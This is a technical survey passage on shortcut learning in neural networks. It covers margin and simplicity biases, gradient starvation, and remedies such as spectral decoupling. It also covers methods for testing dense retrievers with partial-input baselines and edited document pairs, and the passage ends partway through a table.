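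Relying on a cue and memorising its exceptions can take smaller weights than using the intended feature. We can see this by adding 300 noise features to the two-weight model and letting the cue fail in one training example. Using only the intended feature requires a weight of 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. A cue weight of 0.3 gives the ordinary examples a margin of 1.5 and the exception a margin of −1.5. Small weights on the noise features, fitted to the exception's noise, can raise its margin to 1 while adding only about 0.02 to the sum. These weights barely affect the other examples, whose noise is different. The total is about 0.11, so the maximum-margin criterion favours the cue plus one memorised exception over the intended feature.

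Puli and colleagues proved a general version for $n$ training examples, $k$ exceptions and $d$ features. With high probability, the maximum-margin solution depends more on the cue than on the intended feature if $n$ is large enough, fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions, $d$ is at least a constant times $k\log(3n)$, and the cue is large enough. The model can have fewer weights than training examples, as it did in their experiment.

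Larger models have more room to memorise. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that increasing a model's size well beyond the point where it fits all its training data can raise error on the exceptions even as average error falls. They attribute this to models' tendency to memorise as few examples as possible. A model that uses the cue has to memorise only the exceptions. This fits the Waterbirds classifier, whose perfect training accuracy did not carry over to new exceptions.

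The same work found that giving the exceptions more weight in the loss failed in large models, while discarding ordinary examples worked. Extra weight probably fails because the loss on a memorised exception is already close to zero, so multiplying it has little effect. Discarding ordinary examples makes exceptions a larger share of the data, so a model that follows the cue has to memorise much more of it.

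### Simple features and starved gradients

The spurious feature in the two-weight model is easier to learn because it is larger. A cue can also be easier to learn because the rule for using it is simpler. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. On their simplest feature, one piece separates the classes. On the complex features, the classes lie in five or seven alternating bands, so the boundary needs four or six pieces.

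The researchers trained several kinds of network on data in which every feature predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples. Shuffling all the complex features left the network's ranking of the examples perfect, but shuffling the one simple feature reduced it to chance. This held even with 249 complex features and one simple one. With the simple feature removed, the networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, so they had enough capacity to use them.

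In the image version of the experiment, each input showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photo of a car or a truck. Four standard image classifiers relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could distinguish cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photos.

In one experiment, a simple feature was only 95% predictive, while complex features were 100% predictive. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data, even after a search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. Their training accuracy was mostly above 99%, which suggests they had memorised most of the exceptions. A simplicity bias can therefore reduce performance on ordinary test data too.

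These datasets are artificial, and real cues seldom divide clearly into simple and complex. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that the early evidence came from semi-synthetic data because the field had no general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer.

Simplicity explains which cue a network learns first. The network often fails to learn the other cue afterwards, partly because an example has less influence on training once the model classifies it correctly and confidently. In logistic regression this influence is $1/(1+e^{m})$, where $m$ is the margin, so it falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.018 at a margin of 4. In the two-weight model with 5% exceptions, the gradient on the intended weight falls to about a fifth of its initial value once the model has learned the simpler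 cue.

This effect is called gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which described frequent features slowing the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. If $s_1$ is the strength of one feature in the training data and $z_2^*$ is the trained network's response to another, the first feature starves the second when

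$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0.$$

Making the first feature stronger weakens the network's response to the second. This has been proved for two-class problems and very wide networks, whose outputs are nearly linear in their weights, when the two features differ in strength and their learning is coupled. In a small demonstration, a network ignored one of its two inputs after the classes were moved slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them. Longer training and standard regularisation did not make the network use that input.

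Starvation is harmless, and may even prevent overfitting, if the first feature keeps working after deployment. Pezeshki and colleagues discuss a thought experiment in which a network trains on a chess book where red arrows mark the best moves. Once the network has learned to follow the arrows, its loss is zero, so training no longer pushes it to learn chess, even though the book still contains the information about how to play.

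### How predictive and how available a cue is

A network can come to rely on a cue because the cue predicts the label well or because it is easy to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these properties predictivity and availability, and vary them separately. They define predictivity as the probability that a feature's sign matches the label, and they change availability by making a feature larger or passing it through extra layers of nonlinear transformation.

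Their measure of shortcut bias compares the network with the best possible classifier:

$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

The subtraction is needed because the best classifier may also use the shortcut feature, if it adds some information.

When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they favored this shortcut even if it was less predictive. The bias was stronger in deeper networks. It also appeared with images of a circle and a square, where the color of each shape was a clue to the label. ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle's color when the circle was larger, even if that color was the less reliable clue. This may help explain why image classifiers use backgrounds, which usually cover more of an image than the object does.

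Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear models, which seems to contradict the two-weight example. The results probably differ because of the data. Their classes overlapped, so one set of weights was best, and a linear model could reach it whatever the scale of the features. In the two-weight example, many sets of weights classify everything correctly, and the scale of the features determines which one training reaches.

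Predictivity and availability are also harder to separate outside a designed experiment. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation to the true label. On Waterbirds, the measure could miss a shortcut that the network learned later than another, so a tester who finds one easily available cue should keep looking for others.

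### Changing the loss

Puli and colleagues point out that when the intended feature determines the label, as in naming the hair color in a photo, the best predictor for the training data doesn't need a shortcut cue. The usual account of shortcuts, that any good learner will use the cue because it improves predictions on the training distribution, therefore can't be right for such tasks. They attribute the shortcuts to the loss, which rewards ever larger margins even if the margins are uneven.

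Their alternative is to aim for the same margin on every example. In the two-weight model with exceptions, equal margins require

$$w_1 + 5w_2 = w_1 - 5w_2,$$

so $w_2$ must be zero. Puli and colleagues proved the equivalent for their linear problem when there are more examples than features. They designed losses that fall until the margin reaches a threshold and then rise again. On several image and text tasks, these did as well as or better than more expensive methods that train a model twice, and they needed no labels for the cue during training.

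Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed a similar change, which they call spectral decoupling. It replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, so that confidence gained from one cue doesn't shut off learning from the rest. They tested it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos in which blond men make up 0.85% of the training data:

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
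|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 94.6% | 40.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 91.6% | 83.2% |
| Group DRO, which needs labels for the cue | 91.8% | 87.8% |

The data were the same in all three cases, so the standard loss caused much of the failure. However, the comparison somewhat favors spectral decoupling, since this version of it had four settings to tune.

Their other main test is weaker evidence against the loss. In Colored MNIST, the color of a handwritten digit matched its label 80–90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in testing. Spectral decoupling raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. But the dataset deliberately mislabels a quarter of the digits, so a digit's shape could predict at most 75% of the labels. Color was therefore the better cue in training, and a learner with no bias of its own would have used it. The researchers also tuned every method on the test data.

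The network trained with spectral decoupling still learned the color. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the color, it did as badly as the standard network, with 9.4% accuracy. But its predictions from color were less confident, so shape could outweigh color when both were present. A test of whether a model contains a cue can therefore give a different result from a test of whether that cue decides its output.

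### A proof for a nonlinear network

Most proofs in this area cover linear models or networks that behave almost linearly. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves its result for an ordinary network with one hidden layer, with both layers trained together on the logistic loss.

Each input has $d$ coordinates, all +1 or −1. The label is $y = -x_1x_2$, so it is +1 when the first two coordinates differ. This is the XOR function, and neither coordinate is any help without the other. The third coordinate is the spurious cue, which equals $y$ except in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples. The remaining coordinates are random. The proof makes three main assumptions:

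- Exceptions are very rare, with $\lambda$ much smaller than $1/\log d$.
- The initial weights and learning rate are small, the batches are large, and the hidden layer is wide enough.
- Every training step uses new examples.

Under these conditions, after about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the network satisfies

$$\text{accuracy when the cue holds} \geq 1 - d^{-C}, \qquad \text{accuracy when it fails} \leq d^{-C}$$

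with probability at least $1 - d^{-C}$, for some large constant $C$. So in high dimensions it is nearly always right when the cue holds and nearly always wrong when it fails. Other researchers had shown that a similar amount of training is enough to learn XOR when the cue is absent.

In the proof, the weights for both features at first grow by a similar percentage at each step, but the cue gets a head start about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the XOR feature's because it correlates with the label by itself. Soon the network's output depends almost entirely on the cue. As the network classifies the ordinary examples with a growing margin, their gradients shrink exponentially and the XOR feature stops growing. The exceptions still produce large gradients, but they are too rare to keep the XOR feature growing.

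Because the examples are always new, the network cannot memorise them. It fails for a different reason from the linear model that Puli and colleagues studied, which fitted its exceptions through noise.

The result changes if exceptions are more common. The cue stops growing when the margin it produces reaches about

$$\gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda},$$

which is 2.9 when 5% of examples are exceptions. At that point the exceptions pull as hard against the cue as the other examples pull for it. In simulations with a large enough $\lambda$, some neurons picked up the XOR feature after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Other neurons kept the cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case, but a simplified analysis of a single neuron has the XOR feature growing at the rate $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*$. By this formula, raising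 the share of exceptions from 1% to 5% makes it grow about three times as fast.

### Where the cue sits in the network

If the damage were confined to a few layers, a developer could retrain only those. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested whether it is, using four image classifiers, each divided into six blocks. They trained one copy of each classifier on data with a spurious cue, another on clean data, and mixed versions in which some blocks learned from the data with the cue and the rest from clean data. They then compared the versions' errors on clean test images to measure how much each block contributed to the damage.

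Networks encoded the cue across several blocks, and which blocks did most of the encoding depended on the cue. They encoded a small digit stamped on the corner of a picture mostly in the early and middle blocks. For the link between gender and hair color in CelebA, about 60% of the encoding happened in the fifth block.

The fine-tuned models still had most of the features needed for the right answer, but their final layer failed to use them. Across these models, training a final layer on clean data removed 67–88% of the extra error, even though all the earlier blocks had learned from data in which the cue was almost always present. This failure looks much milder than the complete neglect of the intended feature that Shah and colleagues found, but these models had already learned general features from ImageNet before they saw the cue.

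Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that fixes aimed at particular layers need to suit the dataset and the architecture. Their measurements helped predict which changes to a layer's learning rate would work, but not which changes to its weight decay. All the models were image classifiers, so the percentages may not apply to the text encoders in a retriever.

### Learning rate and batch size

The learning rate also affects which cue a network uses. Barsbey and colleagues found that larger learning rates made networks less dependent on spurious cues across many datasets and architectures. On their version of Colored MNIST, choosing the best learning rate rather than the worst raised accuracy on balanced test data by about 4 points for a simple network, 23 for ResNet-18 and 31 for the larger ResNet-50. The biggest difference in any of their experiments was about 50 points.

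They attribute this to the errors a network makes early in training. Large steps quickly increase the size of its outputs, so it makes confident predictions from the cue, which are wrong on the exceptions. Those errors dominate the loss. In the two-weight model with 5% exceptions, if the cue's contribution to the score overshoots to 6, the exceptions supply about 95% of the gradient on the intended weight. A large learning rate therefore acts like giving the exceptions more weight before the network can memorise them. In the experiments, accuracy on balanced data was higher when the exceptions' peak share of the training loss was higher. That correlation supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

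Puli and colleagues had suggested a different reason, that large learning rates keep a model from reaching the maximum-margin solution and so leave its margins more even. Barsbey and colleagues checked this on two datasets and found the opposite, with losses on ordinary examples and exceptions closer together at small learning rates.

Random variation between batches may also reduce shortcut learning. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reports that smaller batches reduced shortcut bias on Colored MNIST, while adding noise to the images increased it. Its theoretical model predicts that training on all the data at once favors the shortcut, while training on small batches favors the intended feature. The model uses a squared-error loss and assumes that separate parts of the network handle the two features. These findings are harder to apply to dense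 retrievers because a smaller batch also gives each query fewer negatives, which changes the task.

### Biased data or biased optimisation

These results support two explanations of shortcut learning, and they lead to different expectations about a repair:

| Repair | If the data are to blame | If the optimisation is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, new loss or learning rate | Reliance on the cue falls only at a cost on ordinary test data | Reliance falls at little cost |
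| More examples in which the cue fails | Reliance falls as the cue becomes less predictive | A few may be memorised, and reliance falls once there are enough |
| Cue made harder to extract but equally predictive | No change | Reliance falls |

Both explanations have good evidence. The data explain the shortcut when the cue adds information that the intended feature lacks, as color did in Colored MNIST. Spectral decoupling lowered training accuracy there from 91.1% to 70.0%, the kind of drop this explanation predicts. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for linear regression, where using a spurious correlation can improve performance on data like the training data. CelebA fits the other explanation better, since a new loss more than doubled worst-group accuracy on the same photos and lowered average accuracy by three points. *Simplicity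 Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) adds that a bias towards simple rules can harm some groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because some groups are harder to learn than others.

However, changes to the optimisation are limited by what the data contain. If the cue in the two-weight model never fails, equal margins require only that $w_1 + 5w_2$ be constant, and the smallest weights that satisfy this are still in the ratio 1:5. No loss that depends only on the margins can distinguish the two features. Someone repairing a conversational retriever should therefore first count the training questions that change the subject. If there are hardly any, they need to add some before trying a new loss or learning rate.

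If there are plenty, the optimisation is a more likely cause. The contrastive loss also gives a query less influence once its correct passage scores well above the negatives, so the model neglects other features, which researchers call feature suppression. But a retriever needs the earlier turns to interpret many questions, so the best possible model would rely on them to some extent. The repair should remove only the excess reliance, which Hermann and colleagues' measure of bias is meant to capture.

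## Testing a retriever by removing part of the query

A conversational retriever should use both the latest question and the earlier turns. A tester can find out how much the question matters by training a second retriever on the earlier turns alone and comparing the two retrievers. This is a partial-input test, which withholds the part of the input that the task depends on. The medical quizzes without pictures were similar. The best-known early partial-input tests used pairs of sentences.

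### Hypothesis-only baselines

In natural language inference, the task behind the MultiNLI dataset, each example pairs a first sentence, the premise, with a second, the hypothesis, and the right answer depends on the premise. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone and tested it on ten datasets. On six of them it beat the usual baseline of always giving the most common label. On SNLI, a set of about 550,000 sentence pairs, it was right 69.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for that baseline. On one smaller dataset it also beat the best published system, which was given the premises.

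SNLI's makers had shown each worker a photo caption and asked for one hypothesis per label, and people tend to contradict a caption in predictable ways. To find the words that gave the labels away, Poliak and colleagues calculated

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w,l)}{\text{count}(w)},$$

the share of a word's occurrences that come with label $l$. If this is close to 1 for some label, the word almost settles the answer by itself.

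Researchers still train such models. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses one in a method to make a full model rely less on these cues.

### The procedure for a retriever

The same idea works for search, with a few changes:

1. **Choose what to withhold.** It should be something a person would need to pick out the right passage. In conversational search this is the latest question.
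2. **Run BM25 on the rest of the query.** A high score means that the remaining words are enough to find many of the right passages.
3. **Train a retriever without the withheld part.** Remove it from the training and test queries, and keep the passages, negatives and settings the same as for the full retriever.
4. **Compare the two retrievers.** Random guessing almost never finds the right passage among millions, so there is no need to correct for lucky guesses, as there is with multiple-choice questions.
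5. **Split the score by question type.** Separate the questions for which the suspected cue points to the right passage from those for which it doesn't.

Step 3 takes the most work. A quicker test skips it and removes the words from the queries of a retriever that is already trained. This tests the actual retriever, but the score may fall just because the shortened queries look unlike its training data. Chen, Lakhotia and colleagues (2021), in *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval*, ran a test of this sort by shuffling the words of each question in Natural Questions. DPR's top-20 accuracy fell from 77.4% to 69.4%, so it kept about 90% of its accuracy without the word order. BM25 stayed at 62.3% because it ignores word order.

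### Removing the latest question

Kim and Kim ran a partial-input test on QReCC, a dataset of conversations paired with a collection of 54 million passages. BM25 had a Recall@10 of 65.1% when the query was the whole conversation. It reached 58.4% without the latest question, about 90% of the full score, and 46.4% with only the previous answer.

They then trained two versions of DPR with in-batch negatives. The version that received the whole conversation scored 59.1%. The version that never saw the latest question scored 46.5%, which is 79% of the full version's score, and its Recall@100 was 85% of the full version's.

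QReCC's conversations explain much of this, because about 78% of the questions come from QuAC, an older dataset whose conversations mostly stay on one subject. In OR-QuAC, another search dataset made from QuAC, all the questions in a conversation even share the same correct passage.

The two retrievers may have succeeded on different questions, so their scores of 59.1% and 46.5% don't show that 79% of the full retriever's successes came from the shortcut. If each question has one right passage, the share of questions that both got right could be anywhere from 5.6% to 46.5%. The real overlap is probably large, but a tester can count it by comparing the two lists of results question by question.

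### First, switch and no-switch questions

Kim and Kim divided some of the questions into three types. A first question opens a conversation and has no history. For later questions, they compared the right passage with the right passage for the previous question, using BM25's word weights. If the two were similar enough, they counted it as a no-switch question, and otherwise as a switch question. These are the Recall@10 scores, in percent:

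| Retriever | Query | All | First | Switch | No-switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Whole conversation | 65.1 | 56.1 | 36.3 | 90.8 |
| BM25 | Earlier turns only | 58.4 | – | 32.8 | 90.3 |
| BM25 | Latest question, rewritten | 50.5 | 56.1 | 52.8 | 65.7 |
| DPR | Whole conversation | 59.1 | 55.7 | 50.3 | 80.8 |
| DPR | Earlier turns only | 46.5 | – | 30.2 | 75.5 |

The rewriting system, GPT2QR, uses a language model to rewrite the latest question so that it makes sense by itself, then gives only that question to BM25. Kim and Kim included it because it is less exposed to the shortcut.

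Removing the latest question made little difference on no-switch questions, where DPR kept 93% of its score and BM25 lost half a point. On switch questions, DPR kept 60% of its score. The full DPR scored 20 points higher at finding the right passages for these questions, so it did make some use of the latest question.

BM25 used the question much less. A short question adds few words to a long conversation, so the earlier turns mostly determine the score. Rewriting raised BM25's recall by 16.5 points on switch questions but lowered it by 25.1 points on no-switch questions. Overall recall fell by 14.6 points, so anyone choosing by the average would have picked BM25 without rewriting, which does worse when the right passage changes.

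Kim and Kim take the comparison between DPR and GPT2QR as further evidence of the shortcut, because DPR was 15 points ahead on no-switch questions but behind on first questions and switch questions. By Recall@10, it was behind by only 0.4 points on first questions and 2.5 on switch questions. These gaps are smaller than the margin of error on each DPR score, which is about four to six points because the three groups contain 267, 573 and 279 questions. The gaps are much larger by Recall@100, where DPR scored 77.6% against 99.1% on first questions and 71.5% against 88.0% on switch questions. But a first question has no history to mislead the retriever, so part of DPR's weakness must have come from something else, such as poor word matching or having learned too little about how to read questions.

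The split also covers only 1,119 of the 8,209 test questions, because Kim and Kim left out the ones from QuAC. The word "switch" can be misleading, because the rule detects a change in the right passage's words, which need not be a change of subject. For example, the question about how many films "the actor" played "the character" in counts as a switch question, although the conversation is still about Roger Moore and James Bond. The rule suits a test for this shortcut because it picks out the questions for which a passage similar to the last one is likely to be wrong.

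### Hard negatives as a repair

Kim and Kim suspected that in-batch negatives encouraged the shortcut because a retriever can reject most of them without reading the latest question. They added one hard negative per training example, drawn at random from the top 100 passages of a search, and tried three ways of running that search:

| Source of the hard negative | All | First | Switch | No-switch |
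|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 55.7 | 50.3 | 80.8 |
| Another DPR, given a human rewrite of the question | 71.6 | 64.0 | 57.9 | 86.7 |
| BM25, given the whole conversation | 73.5 | 65.5 | 61.8 | 85.5 |
| The DPR from the first row, given the whole conversation | 76.1 | 70.9 | 63.0 | 88.1 |

The negatives in the last row came from the retriever that had learned the shortcut. When it retrieves a wrong passage because the passage resembles the earlier turns, that passage can become a negative in the next round of training. Similarity to the earlier turns then no longer helps to distinguish it from the right passage. The retriever trained with these negatives beat the best earlier system on QReCC by 11 points.

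Hard negatives raised Recall@10 by 15.2 points on first questions, 12.7 on switch questions and 7.3 on no-switch questions. Kim and Kim read the larger gains on first and switch questions as a sign that the retriever depended less on the shortcut. But no-switch questions had less room to improve. Hard negatives removed 38% of the failures on no-switch questions, 34% on first questions and 26% on switch questions. MRR rose by almost the same amount for all three types, by 0.12, 0.11 and 0.12. This pattern looks more like a general improvement in retrieval than mainly a reduction in shortcut use.

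The OR-QuAC results support the same conclusion. The shortcut almost always works on that dataset, yet hard negatives from the model raised Recall@5 from 63.9% to 75.9%. Removing a shortcut can't explain a gain on questions where the shortcut already works.

Hard negatives may have reduced the retriever's dependence on the shortcut. The gap between no-switch and switch questions narrowed from 30.5 to 25.1 points, but with groups this small the change could be chance, and Kim and Kim trained each model only once. A better check would be to train a version without the latest question on the same hard negatives. If the full retriever beat that version by a wider margin than it did without hard negatives, especially on switch questions, hard negatives would have made it rely more on the latest question. The study doesn't report this comparison, so its evidence that hard negatives improve retrieval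 is much stronger than its evidence that they remove the shortcut.

The repair also took a lot of computation. Training took two hours on eight GPUs, while indexing QReCC's passages took 28 hours, and mining negatives with the model requires an extra round of indexing and searching. Kim and Kim had tried hiding parts of the history during training, which takes less computation, but found it less effective.

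Later studies of conversational search still encounter the same problem. *MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark of conversations with several turns, found that searching with the whole conversation consistently did worse than searching with the last turn alone, and often retrieved the same passages repeatedly. *Comprehensive Comparison of RAG Methods Across Multi-Domain Conversational QA* (2026) found that the effect depends on the dataset. Retrieval improved with each turn on two datasets with a steady context and got worse on two designed to change topic. On QReCC and three others, retrieval stayed the same up to the fifth turn. *Learning Contextual Retrieval for Robust Conversational Search* (2025) describes a retriever that reads the whole conversation but takes its query vector from the part that represents the latest question.

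Testers should also score retrieval separately from the final answer. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) compared questions asked all at once with the same questions spread over several turns. Even when the system found all the supporting passages in both cases, its answers scored 11.6 points lower when the question was spread over several turns, a gap that removing a retrieval shortcut would not have closed.

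### What a partial-input test cannot show

A high score without the latest question means that a retriever could do well while ignoring it, but doesn't prove that the full retriever does so. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this distinction on sentence pairs. On SNLI, RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, reached 70% accuracy from the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences. They then took examples that a simple model or the hypothesis-only model had answered correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the right label changed. In one case, they changed a girl walking an ox through a green field to a girl riding an ox through the Sahara, which made the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" true. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep giving the old label.

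The full model got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples right and had similar results on 300 examples from a related task. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that it had learned to use the premise in spite of the cues. But accuracy was only 42% when the edit turned a neutral pair into one where the hypothesis follows from the premise. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated this kind of test on more tasks and datasets and found that full models sometimes rely on the partial input, depending on the task and the data.

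A tester could do the same with conversations by taking those for which the history-only retriever finds the right passage, writing a new last question that a different passage answers, and checking whether the full retriever retrieves the new passage. Switch questions come close to this, but they also differ from no-switch questions in other ways, such as difficulty. Editing only the last question keeps the history exactly the same.

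A low score without the latest question is just as easy to misread. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that it doesn't clear a dataset. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that only the combination gave the label:

| Code word in the premise | Follows | Contradicts | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | with B | with F | with D |
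| C | with D | with B | with F |
| E | with F | with D | with B |

Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so a model that sees only one sentence can do no better than chance, but one that sees both can get every example right by memorising the nine combinations of code words, without understanding either sentence.

Real data contain weaker versions of this. A BERT classifier given only the hypothesis labeled 70.1% of SNLI examples correctly. When Feng and colleagues added just the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose to 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples that had seemed free of shortcuts. For instance, when the added noun was "camera", it correctly labeled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, apparently because people who face a camera in SNLI are usually smiling.

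In search, the obvious cue that a partial-input test can miss is the words a question shares with the right passage, as in SQuAD. Removing the question would also remove this cue, so the score would fall and the data would look sound. Running BM25 with the full query can reveal the cue. Each partial-input test checks only the cues left in the input, so someone has to think of the others.

### Common and rare entities

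A single question has no earlier turns to remove, but splitting the score by how well known the person or thing in the question is can still expose a weakness. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) introduced EntityQuestions, a set of short questions made from facts in the database Wikidata, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?". Thousands of questions can share that wording, and only the name identifies the passage the retriever should find.

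Dense retrievers did far worse on these questions than BM25 and, as *With Argus Eyes* (2026) notes, worked mainly for common entities that they had met in training. This matters because developers often add search to a language model to make up for what it doesn't know about rare subjects. Yamada, Ri and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers*, compared the top-20 accuracy of several retrievers:

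| Retriever | EntityQuestions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 71.2% | 59.1% |
| DPR | 56.8% | 79.3% |
| gte-base | 70.8% | 77.0% |
| bge-base | 71.0% | 82.3% |
| e5-base | 72.4% | 86.2% |

The newer models have caught up with BM25 on EntityQuestions, but they are 18 to 27 points ahead of it on Natural Questions. An overall score on EntityQuestions still mixes common and rare entities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, separated them by frequency. These are the same kind of top-20 scores on EntityQuestions:

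| Retriever | Rare (10–100) | Less common (100–10,000) | Common (over 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 63.5% | 66.7% | 69.2% |
| BGE | 60.3% | 69.8% | 75.2% |
| Gemma | 61.1% | 71.5% | 82.7% |
| NV-Embed | 61.6% | 70.7% | 84.3% |

BM25 lost about 6 points from common to rare entities, and NV-Embed lost 23. On EntityQuestions, Zhang and colleagues' claim that BM25 beats all the dense retrievers on rare entities depends on the cutoff. In the top ten passages, Gemma scored 49.3%, NV-Embed 48.4% and BM25 48.3%. On PopQA, a similar dataset, BM25 was clearly ahead on rare entities, with 66.8% in the top 20 against 62.3% for NV-Embed, but NV-Embed led by 90.6% to 61.1% on common ones. In all these scores, a passage counts as a success if it contains the answer, even if it is about someone else born in the same town.

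Chen and colleagues tested whether a single vector can represent rare names well enough, which some researchers had doubted. They trained a dense retriever to imitate BM25, using 37 million sentences from Wikipedia as queries and BM25's top ten passages as the right answers. This retriever scored 68.4% on EntityQuestions without training on it, close to BM25's 70.8%. Joining its vectors to DPR's raised DPR's score from 56.6% to 73.6%. The design of a dense retriever therefore doesn't prevent it from matching rare names, and DPR's training must be responsible for much of its weakness.

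Two later methods add the missing knowledge in other ways. Yamada and colleagues gave bge-base an extra vector for each entity mentioned in the text, computed from Wikipedia passages about that entity. This raised its score on EntityQuestions from 71.0% to 76.8% and left its score on Natural Questions almost unchanged, as one would hope from a method aimed at entities. Zhang and colleagues trained the retriever Contriever on artificial questions about rare entities. They selected questions whose text another model could reconstruct from their vectors. Contriever's score on rare entities in EntityQuestions rose from 53.3% to 68.1%. But the training also included EntityQuestions' own 176,600 training questions, and choosing the artificial questions at random gave 67.7%, so the selection method added little on that measure.

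Common entities can hide another problem, because a retriever may already have learned the answer. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, found that eight retrievers, from DPR to Qwen3-Embedding, tended to score a passage higher if it contained the answer that the underlying language model predicted. The more strongly the model predicted an answer, the larger the advantage, with correlations from 0.21 for DPR to 0.52 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-Embedding. The experiment used short artificial sentences and one-token answers, so the effect may differ in real documents. This bias could improve a retriever's test results on well-known facts and worsen them when the facts have changed. A tester who splits questions by entity frequency should include some well-known entities with a recent change, such as a company with a new chief executive,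 and check whether the retriever still scores passages with the old answer higher.

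## Testing a retriever with documents that differ in one property

Removing words from a query shows which parts of the query a retriever needs. A tester can find out which properties of a document raise its score by keeping the query the same and changing one property of the document. If a passage's score drops when the answer moves from the first sentence to the last, and nothing else has changed, the position of the answer affects the score.

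Testing a dense retriever with documents that differ in one property takes little compute, because a passage's score depends only on the passage and the query. The tester doesn't have to index a collection or train a second model.

### The procedure and its forerunners

1. **Choose one property**, such as the length of the document or the position of the answer.
2. **Write two documents for a query** that are alike in every other way.
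3. **Score both documents** for that query and subtract one score from the other.
4. **Repeat this for many queries**, usually a few hundred.
5. **Test the paired difference.** The usual choice is a paired t-test, which calculates

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sigma_d/\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of pairs.

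Some queries produce high scores with almost any document, and subtracting the scores within each pair removes that variation. Suppose that moving the answer to the end lowers the score by 0.02 on average, and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.04. With 250 pairs, $t$ is 7.9. If position had no effect, $t$ would fall beyond ±2 only about 5% of the time.

Similar tests already existed for sentence pairs. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a set of examples in which the second sentence uses only words from the first. In MultiNLI, such a second sentence usually follows from the first, so a model can learn to answer "yes" whenever the words match. That answer is wrong for half of the HANS examples. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI but 0% on HANS examples that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer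 called the judge".

In *ABNIRML*, MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues (2020) developed pair tests for search. In one, they added an irrelevant sentence to the end of a relevant passage. This tended to lower the passage's BM25 score but more often raised its score from rankers built on the language models BERT and T5. These rankers read the query and passage together, so they are not dense retrievers.

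MacAvaney and colleagues obtained their pairs by matching existing documents that differed in the chosen property, editing documents, and taking pairs from datasets made for other purposes, such as news articles with their summaries. Matched documents are natural but may also differ in ways nobody has measured. Editing gives more control, but the edited documents may not resemble those in a real search engine's index.

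### Five properties of a document

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested dense retrievers by editing documents. They started from Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia texts in which annotators have marked facts and the sentences that support them. Each fact links two entities, as in "Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich". They wrote a question template for each kind of fact. For this example, the question is "Where was Albert Einstein educated?" and the answer is the University of Zurich.

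They kept only questions for which a single sentence in the document contained both entities. They could then move this evidence sentence, or remove it, and know exactly where the answer was. The other building blocks were sentences that named the entity in the question but not the answer, and neutral sentences that named neither. Each test used 250 questions, with one pair of documents for each:

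| Property | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Evidence sentence, then neutral sentences | Sentence that names the entity without the answer, then neutral sentences |
| Position | Evidence sentence first | Evidence sentence last |
| Literal match | Same short name as in the question | Longest name for the same entity |
| Brevity | Evidence sentence alone | Evidence sentence, then neutral sentences |
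| Repetition | Evidence sentence and two more sentences that name the entity | Evidence sentence and two neutral sentences |

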